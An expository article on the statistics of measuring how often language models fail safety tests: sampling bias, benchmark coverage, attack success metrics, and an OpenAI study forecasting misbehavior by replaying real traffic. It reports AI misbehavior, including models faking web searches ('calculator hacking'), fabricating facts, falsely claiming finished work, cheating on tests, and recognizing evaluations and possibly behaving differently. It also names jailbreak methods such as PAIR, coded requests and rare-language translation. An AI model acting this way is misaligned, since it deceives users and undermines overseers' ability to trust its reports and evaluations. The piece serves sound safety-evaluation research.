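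A random sample of prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate F, meaning that the estimate is correct on average. A randomly drawn prompt is of kind i with probability qᵢ, and the model's answer to it is harmful with probability pᵢ. The chance that one draw produces a harmful answer is q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …, which is F no matter how many kinds there are, so a sample of N prompts produces NF failures on average. The standard deviation of the measured rate, √(F(1 − F)/N), depends only on F and N, so a longer tail doesn't make the estimate noisier.

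Rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 prompts and a tester tries 10,000. About 90.5% of the time, the tester sees no failures and measures a rate of zero. About 9% of the time, the tester sees exactly one and measures 1 in 10,000, ten times the true rate. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, the tester sees two or more and overestimates the rate at least twentyfold. These results average out to the true rate, but no single test of this size can produce it, because the lowest nonzero result is 1 in 10,000. To be fairly sure of measuring a rate to within 20%, a tester needs about 100 failures, which at this rate takes about ten million prompts.

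A random sample of traffic also contains few jailbreaks. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a sample of 10,000 includes about ten. The sample still gives an unbiased estimate of how often users in general receive harmful answers, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often jailbreaks succeed. Measuring that requires a sample of jailbreak attempts, which someone first has to identify. The traffic estimate also applies only to the period when the prompts were collected, so it doesn't cover tricks that attackers start using later.

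With a limited budget, testers can measure the overall failure rate better by trying more prompts than by drawing more answers to each one. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts are about as informative as single answers to 1,800 prompts, although testers could have used the same number of answers to try 10,000 prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that testing each prompt once underestimates the risk in operation, which is true of the chance that a given prompt ever fails.

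Running each prompt several times helps identify which prompts are risky. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama-3.1-8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. A single answer matched that verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time.

### What a test with no failures shows

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent prompts all get harmless answers is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, and is lower still for higher rates. After N trials without a failure, 3/N is therefore an approximate upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

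For 10,000 prompts, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in the example above. A test of this size with no failures therefore can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts from one that fails 20 times as often. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 prompts without a failure.

The rule is well established in medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how many patients a trial included and how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness also matters in a jailbreak test, because the judge can miss harmful answers. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit on the true rate is 5/N instead of 3/N.

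Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to public safety tests. If a model passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the failure rate can be put below 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them would put the rate below 0.14%, or one in 701.

Kaur also calculated how strongly a test with no failures supports a claim that a model has improved. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Finding exactly one is still about seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. But a test this small provides almost no evidence about rarer failures. If the claim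 is a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, finding no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

These limits assume that prompts are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts written from one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts, which roughly doubles the upper limit. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the families matter.

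The limit also applies only to the distribution that the test prompts came from. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless we know something about how the two are related. A model could fail every time on a kind of prompt that makes up most of its traffic but never appears in the test.

### Measuring the total without finding the list

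A test can measure how often a model fails without showing most of the ways it fails. Suppose a model has 1,000 types of failure, each occurring once in ten million prompts. Together they occur once in 10,000 prompts. A test of 10,000 random prompts would produce one failure on average, but it would have only about a 0.1% chance of triggering any given type.

With a million prompts, the tester expects 100 failures and can measure the total rate fairly well. Those failures would include about 95 types, leaving about 905 unseen. If the developers fixed every type they had seen, the failure rate would fall by less than 10%. Seeing all 1,000 types would take about 75 million prompts on average.

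In IBM's software, by contrast, fixing a few common faults made a large difference. Many distinct failures, each seen once, suggest that a model is closer to the example with 1,000 types.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey insects in a rain forest, because any sample misses many rare species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to make other software crash. One of these methods estimates the chance that the next test will find a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. In the example, about 90 types would appear exactly once in a million prompts, so the estimate is 0.009%. The true chance is almost the same, since the 905 unseen types each occur once in ten million prompts.

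This estimate requires a rule for when two failures are of the same type, but not a list of the missing failures. It also assumes that the next prompt comes from the same source as the earlier ones. In tests on six programs that ran for a total of 8.2 months, Böhme found that such estimates had fairly low bias even for a fuzzer that chose new inputs based on earlier results. An attacker who finds prompts by a different method could still find new failures much faster than the estimate implies.

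### Six ways to choose prompts

Many tests don't sample traffic at random. The resulting error in the measured failure rate depends on how the testers chose the prompts and on which prompts make the model fail. In an earlier example, common prompts made up 60% of traffic and caused failures 0.01% of the time, while rare prompts made up 40% and caused failures 0.1% of the time. The table compares that case with the reverse, in which common prompts cause failures ten times as often as rare ones. In both cases, the common prompts are assumed to form ten clusters and the rare ones 990.

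| How testers choose prompts | Average result if rare prompts fail more (true rate 0.046%) | Average result if common prompts fail more (true rate 0.064%) | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 0.046% | 0.064% | None on average |
| Most frequent prompts only | 0.010% | 0.100% | Too low if rare prompts fail more, too high if common ones do |
| One prompt per cluster | 0.099% | 0.011% | Too high if rare prompts fail more, too low if common ones do |
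| Handwritten set | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | Unknown |
| Prompts that failed before | 0.088% | 0.094% | Too high for the same model, unknown for a new one |
| Stratified sample with weights | 0.046% | 0.064% | None if the weights are right |

In the first case, but not the second, testing only frequent prompts produces the error that the long-tail argument predicts. Taking one prompt per cluster gives rare prompts too much weight, because a cluster that receives one prompt a month counts as much as one that receives a million.

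Testers may weight prompts equally because they lack traffic data. *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) notes that when software testers don't know how often each class of input occurs, they give every class the same probability. For a language model, this assumes that no class of prompts is more common than any other.

Handwritten sets of test prompts include only what their writers thought of, so the measured failure rate can be higher than the rate in ordinary use, and the sets can still miss a skilled attacker's tricks.

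Testing a model on prompts it has failed before overstates its failure rate, because prompts with a high failure probability are more likely to enter the set. In the first case in the table, 87% of past failures come from rare prompts, so the set consists mostly of these riskier prompts. The error would usually be much larger in practice, since failure probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude between prompts. But if developers then train a new model to refuse these particular prompts, its failure rate on them may be close to zero even though similar prompts still cause failures.

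In stratified sampling, testers divide traffic into kinds, test each kind separately, and average the failure rates, weighting each by that kind's share of traffic. This removes the bias if the shares are right and the prompts tested are typical of their kinds. Testers don't need weights if they make the number of tests for each kind proportional to its share.

Proportional sampling is a practical method that came out of a long dispute in software engineering over random and targeted tests. It is always at least as likely as a random sample of the same size to find a failure. For example, if half of all inputs always fail and the other half never do, two random tests miss the problem 25% of the time, but one test from each half always finds it. The advantage nearly disappears when failures are rare. In the first case in the table, a sample of 1,000 prompts contains no failures about 63.1%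 of the time with either method.

Targeting the right kind of prompt helps more. If the tester draws all 1,000 prompts from the rare kinds and those cause failures more often, the chance of finding at least one failure rises from 37% to 63%. If the common prompts cause failures more often instead, the chance falls from 47% to 10%. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that tests drawn from expected use sometimes find more bugs than tests designed to find them.

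The two methods also support different conclusions. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) explains that testers can estimate a program's reliability from tests drawn from expected use, if they have described that use accurately. A targeted test doesn't give the overall failure rate unless testers also sample other kinds of prompts and weight the results by how common each kind is. OpenAI has tested the same models both ways, with sampled traffic and with deliberately hard prompts.

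### What public test sets cover

Public test sets differ a great deal from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from the LMSYS collection. On two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. We'd expect this of sets designed to contain harmful requests, and it doesn't show how closely they resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

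Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, checked which kinds of attack the public tests include. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers. After merging duplicates, they had 2,521 distinct attacks, which they sorted into 507 types. They then arranged the types in a 24-cell grid of four attacker goals by six ways around a model's defenses.

The three main benchmarks in the audit were HarmBench and two tests of AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They covered at most six of the 24 cells, and HarmBench shared none with the other two. Three more public benchmarks, including AdvBench, added no new cells. None of these benchmarks covered attacks meant to slow a model down or run up its costs.

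The result depends on what counts as one kind of attack, as it does for prompts. The six cells contain about 80% of the 507 attack types, because researchers have published most about the kinds of attack that benchmarks test. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because they consider research attention a poor guide to how serious a threat is. The audit counted attacks that researchers describe, not those that attackers use, so neither figure shows what share of real attacks the benchmarks cover.

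The gap also looks smaller for jailbreaks alone. Of the 377 attack types that aim to get around safety training, 364 are in the four cells that HarmBench covers at least partly. But a benchmark counts as covering a cell if it tests any attack in it, and HarmBench has only 18 attack methods. It could therefore miss most of the 364 types even though it covers nearly every relevant cell.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with publicly available weights for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the newest large benchmark. They used 264 harmful requests, both in their original form and rewritten with jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, sorts jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms within eight categories. The researchers note that the benchmark includes at least one mechanism from every category but not all 17, and that it leaves out attacks that take several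 messages, use images or target agents.

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Neither figure estimates a failure rate in ordinary use or among real attackers, because the benchmark's designers selected both the requests and the attacks:

- They began with about 12,000 prompts and kept only those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely. From these they favored prompts that most of the models had handled safely, and reviewers then chose short, direct ones that were easy to rewrite.
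- They tried several settings for each jailbreak on a separate group of prompts and kept the settings that worked most often.

The first step shows how choosing prompts by past failures can inflate a failure rate. Every chosen request had produced unsafe answers from at least 17% of the 12 screening models, but the same requests produced unsafe answers only 11.08% of the time on the benchmark's eight models. Those eight models may have been safer, though the rate would probably have fallen even on the original 12, because some of the first failures happened by chance and wouldn't recur.

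The effect of the jailbreaks also varied widely between models. The three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often to the jailbreaks than to the original requests. If the overall average counts every model equally, the average change for the five larger models must have been close to zero, and three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that some models may have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or recognized the jailbreak and refused because of it. On some models, known jailbreaks may therefore work much less well than new ones would.

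### Counting success across variants

Many jailbreak methods have settings that an attacker can change, and researchers often report only the success rate of the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should also report the average success rate over all settings and the share of requests for which at least one setting worked.

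Two attack methods were tested on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The first, PAIR, uses one language model to rewrite prompts for another. On Mistral-7B, the best of its three templates succeeded on 69% of requests, and 88% of requests succeeded with at least one template. The second method teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. The best of its 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting.

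The success rate of the best setting therefore overstates how well a typical setting works. It is also lower than the rate an attacker can achieve by trying every setting, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call union coverage. To compare the best setting with a typical one, they propose variant sensitivity, the gap between the best and average success rates divided by the best rate. For the coded attack on Mistral-7B it was 0.80, meaning that the average rate was 80% below the best.

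Union coverage may be high because unusual variants reach requests that the best one misses, which would support the long-tail argument, or because 36 settings give the attacker 36 answers to each request. If the same coded prompt had a 16% chance of success on every try, 36 tries would succeed on more than 99% of requests. The same problem applies to the three PAIR templates, which succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests after one round of rewriting. If these successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on about 49% of requests, close to the measured 48%. To find out whether the templates reach different requests, the researchers would have to run one template three times and compare the results.

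Chouldechova and colleagues show that repeating unaltered requests can be a strong baseline. They drew 50 answers to each of 160 such requests from Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but repetition succeeded nearly as often as the best method.

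### Unstable success rates

Even with fixed prompts, a reported success rate can change when researchers repeat the measurement. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using language models as judges. These judges can give different verdicts on the same answer if their temperature is above zero. When the researchers counted a success only if ten verdicts in a row were "harmful", success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. For example, PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%.

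Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically too high. Their results clearly show that the rates are unstable, but the drop doesn't directly measure how much they are inflated, because requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row also removes some real successes. A judge that correctly flags a harmful answer 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, but that only makes the verdicts consistent, not necessarily correct.

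Judges can also make larger errors on unusual prompts than on ordinary ones, which would distort any comparison of the two. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models. Translating requests into less common languages, such as Zulu and Guarani, had the highest success rate (96.0%) when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but the lowest (2.7%) when the judge was a language model with detailed grading instructions. Of 50 answers the researchers examined from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. Relying on the first judge would therefore have greatly exaggerated how often rare languages defeat safety training.

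In the same study, changing the number of tries reversed the ranking of two methods. A method that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that uses science-fiction scenarios succeeded on 32%. After the researchers cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one and gave the science-fiction method five answers instead of one, the rates were 16% and 66%. They didn't repeat the full experiment, so some of the change could be due to chance. They recommend publishing success rates for several numbers of tries and giving unaltered requests the same number of tries.

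The measured failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model that gave harmful answers to four of 328 test prompts. That suggests a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, the rate per answer was 0.24%, and if all five answers to each were harmful, it was 1.2%. Users receive answers, so their risk on prompts like these is the rate per answer.

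Small tests also make it hard to tell whether a new model is safer than an old one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, while a test the size of AdvBench would have only a 23% chance. In nine safety documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results for related prompts were correlated, so readers can't work out how much evidence of safety a test with no harmful outcomes provides.

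## What happened when sampled traffic was compared with hard prompts

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used both sampled traffic and hard prompts to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts against the model's behavior after release. This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing how the choice of prompts changes a predicted failure rate.

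### Replaying old conversations

Their sampling method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
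4. The researchers freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior, and another model grades the new answers. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The publisher of the detective chatbot could do this by cutting off last month's chats after a reader's message and having the new chatbot write the next reply. The publisher wouldn't have to guess how readers might try to get the murderer's name, because the chats already contain their attempts.

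The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

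The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI's employees, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. People trying to jailbreak a model may prefer a Temporary Chat or send automated attempts through the API, so the sample may contain a smaller share of attacks than OpenAI's traffic as a whole.

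### Forecasts from hard prompts

The hard prompts were OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 11 content categories. Since these prompts produce far more failures than ordinary ones, Williams and colleagues had to convert the results into forecasts for real traffic. For each category, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the hard-prompt failure rates and real failure rates of the three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. The last four columns of this table give flagged answers per 100,000:

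| Category | Unsafe answers to hard prompts (GPT-5.4) | Forecast from hard prompts | Forecast from replayed traffic | GPT-5.2's real rate | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
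| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

In every category where the hard prompts produced any unsafe answers, they did so between about 60 times (sexual content) and more than 1,200 times (violence) as often as real traffic. Most of this gap is by design, because nearly all real requests are harmless. But the gap varies so much between categories that no single multiplier would convert one rate into the other.

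The hard prompts greatly overstated the everyday failure rate in seven categories but missed real failures in two. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts about extremism, though all four gave some in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use fell only slightly. OpenAI may have fixed the failures it knew about without fixing similar ones, but the study didn't test this.

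Hard prompts can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer prompts from a fixed set of jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra did. The company says this was expected because the attacks were designed to work on earlier models.

### Predicting whether failures would rise or fall

Developers often want to know whether a new model will have a higher or lower failure rate than the old one. The researchers compared the two methods on nine categories in each of three model changes, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed traffic correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, replayed traffic was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

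Much of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. In those cases, the hard prompts produced no unsafe answers before or after the change, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Replayed traffic was right all three times, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rise was from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of one flagged answer if each replay covered about 200,000 conversations. Without extremism, replayed traffic was right in nine of ten cases and hard prompts in seven.

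In the 14 cases with smaller changes, hard prompts did slightly better, with nine correct predictions to eight. Across all 27 cases, replaying sampled traffic gave 20 correct predictions and hard prompts gave 16. Sampled traffic did better overall in these data, but by less than the headline percentages suggest.

### How close the rates were

Replayed traffic also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's failure rate in six of the nine categories. The advantage was largest for sexual content and the two categories where hard prompts had found nothing. If neither method were better, an average advantage at least this large would arise about 4.7% of the time (p = 0.047).

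That result is weaker than it looks because of when the researchers made their forecasts. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. In that set, replayed traffic beat hard prompts in seven of nine categories, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the results. They later corrected a mistake that had made the hard-prompt forecasts worse, which reduced the simulation's wins from eight categories to six. Williams and colleagues therefore say the final comparison should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

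Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three models, the forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But some kinds of misbehavior are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that gets their order roughly right will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

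The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, but it did slightly worse on average, using a score that measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. A typing error had hidden the average result. The registered rate at which GPT-5.2 fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3. With the wrong number, the simulation had done better on average, though not significantly.

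The simulation would also have nearly tied with the other method if one category, "calculator hacking", were excluded. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

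The simulation did better where failure rates changed most. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, though, because selecting those categories guarantees that the old rate is wrong by at least that factor. Developers also can't know before release which categories will change. Still, the old rate can never predict a change, so a method that matches its accuracy on average and does better on large changes is useful.

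Although the simulation sampled real traffic, its forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 content categories. The forecasts total about 222 flags per 100,000 answers, compared with 312 in real use. The long-tail argument probably doesn't explain this shortfall. It applies to tests that leave out rare prompts, and this sample included them roughly as often as they occurred in the eligible traffic.

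### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's prompts changed after the old conversations, or because the test environment differed from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the prompts are the same, so any difference between that replay and the real rate comes from the test environment or chance. To isolate the change in prompts, they then compared GPT-5.4's answers to messages from its own users with its answers to messages from GPT-5.2's users.

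The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was running the new model through different software than the real product uses, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a file may return different content on another day.

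For these models, new or newly popular prompts were a fairly small source of error. This is some evidence that a sample of old traffic doesn't quickly become useless as people invent new prompts. But the conversations were only a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same would hold after a large change in what models can do. An attack that spreads quickly could also change the rate of one kind of failure without much changing the overall mix of prompts.

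For the median kind of misbehavior, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so not all of this variation came from users. The researchers sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of conversation, but now think using only the most recent traffic might have worked better.

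### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public chat log from 2023 and 2024. The average error for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

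*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An error that size would be serious for a single category, but it is small relative to the range of the rates, which varied by a factor of about 10,000. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior tied to tools and longer tasks as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and about 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting.

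WildChat's users, topics and period differ from those of recent ChatGPT traffic, yet its estimates of failure rates were usually within a factor of three of the rates in that traffic. This suggests that failure rates in ordinary chat don't depend heavily on the exact mix of prompts. But if WildChat lacks a whole kind of use, a larger sample from it won't help estimate the failure rate for that use.

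Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 prompts sampled from WildChat to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods agreed on which model behaved better in 53 of 55 pairs.

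Hard prompts may therefore rank models correctly even when they are a poor guide to how often failures occur. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious misbehavior, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as making things up. In the second case, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, dangerous failures. They also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates.

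### When a model recognizes a test

A test can also understate failures if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would with a real user. This can happen with both common and rare prompts, so it is a separate problem from the one in the long-tail argument.

To measure recognition, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used other monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. The paper reports these rates:

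| Source of conversations | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

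The first column shows that GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. A model can recognize a mathematics exam without answering any differently, so the other two columns are better evidence of a possible problem. In the scheming tests, another monitor rated from 0 to 4 how much the model's awareness of an alignment test had influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14, compared with 0.0006 in real use.

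None of these figures shows how much the measured failure rate would change if the model didn't recognize the test. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes its environment for a toy one, which would make the test overstate rather than understate failures.

Models' ability to recognize tests probably doesn't explain why hard prompts gave worse forecasts than replayed traffic. The Challenging Prompts also came from real conversations, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. The table includes no standard jailbreak sets, so it is unclear how often models recognize those as tests.

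Models may more easily recognize replayed conversations as tests as they improve and their tasks get more complicated. OpenAI has also used replays to test later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which misbehaved more often in them than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

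In those replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of recognizing a test, Astra received about 57% fewer flags. Test recognition that the models put in writing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but this check can't detect recognition that a model doesn't write down.

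### Rare failures and rare prompts

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. OpenAI puts the practical limit of these experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages and says the method can't replace red-teaming. Some kinds of harm matter even at a rate of one in ten million messages, because a service that handles a billion messages would produce about 100 cases.

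The automated audit has a similar limit. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared, and it found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The researchers calculated that they should have noticed any new kind occurring in more than about 0.003% of answers, assuming the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the assumption holds for subtler behavior.

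The forecasts also cover much more than jailbreaks. Disallowed content accounts for only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's flags, and most of the rest are for problems such as fabricated facts and false claims about finished work. As with the flagged answers in WildChat, a content flag doesn't show that the user attempted a jailbreak. Because the same model graded the answers before and after release, the forecasts could accurately predict its grades even if those grades were wrong.

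The researchers didn't group failures by how rare the prompts were, so the better forecasts from the random sample don't show that rare prompts cause most failures.

OpenAI probably already has the data to find out whether rare prompts account for most successful jailbreaks. At GPT-5.4's real rates, 700,000 answers would contain about 2,200 content flags. Researchers could sort the prompts into kinds by a rule set in advance, separate jailbreaks from plain requests, and count how many flagged answers came from rare kinds. OpenAI has not published such a count.

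## How to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures that matter are too rare to appear even in OpenAI's large replays of old conversations. Researchers have tried to estimate how often such failures happen by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test, by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase, and by splitting one very unlikely event into several likelier ones. The conclusions each method can support depend on where the prompts come from.

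### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Two prompts that both got refusals in a test may have very different failure probabilities, say 0.01% and 5%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a way to use that difference:

1. Testers draw prompts at random and measure the failure probability p of each one.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
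3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds, and convert it back into a probability.

Solving the line for the score gives

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The result, pₙ, is the forecast of the worst-prompt risk among n prompts. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The upper tails of many distributions come to resemble that of a Gumbel distribution, which makes the line nearly straight.

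Suppose the publisher of the detective chatbot tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest gives away the murderer in 1% of answers, the tenth riskiest does so in 0.1%, and the scores of the ten riskiest prompts lie on a line. That line has a slope of about −5.7 and an intercept of about −15.6. For 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.5, so the forecast score is −0.72. The publisher should therefore expect the riskiest of the next 100,000 prompts to give away the murderer in about 13% of answers, even though no tested prompt did so in more than 1%.

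The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100%. In this example, the forecast rises from 1% for one prompt in 1,000 to 4.6% for one in 10,000, 13% for one in 100,000 and 26% for one in a million. If the publisher had plotted ln p instead, a line through the same points would have reached 100% at one prompt in 100,000 and an impossible 1,000% at one in a million.

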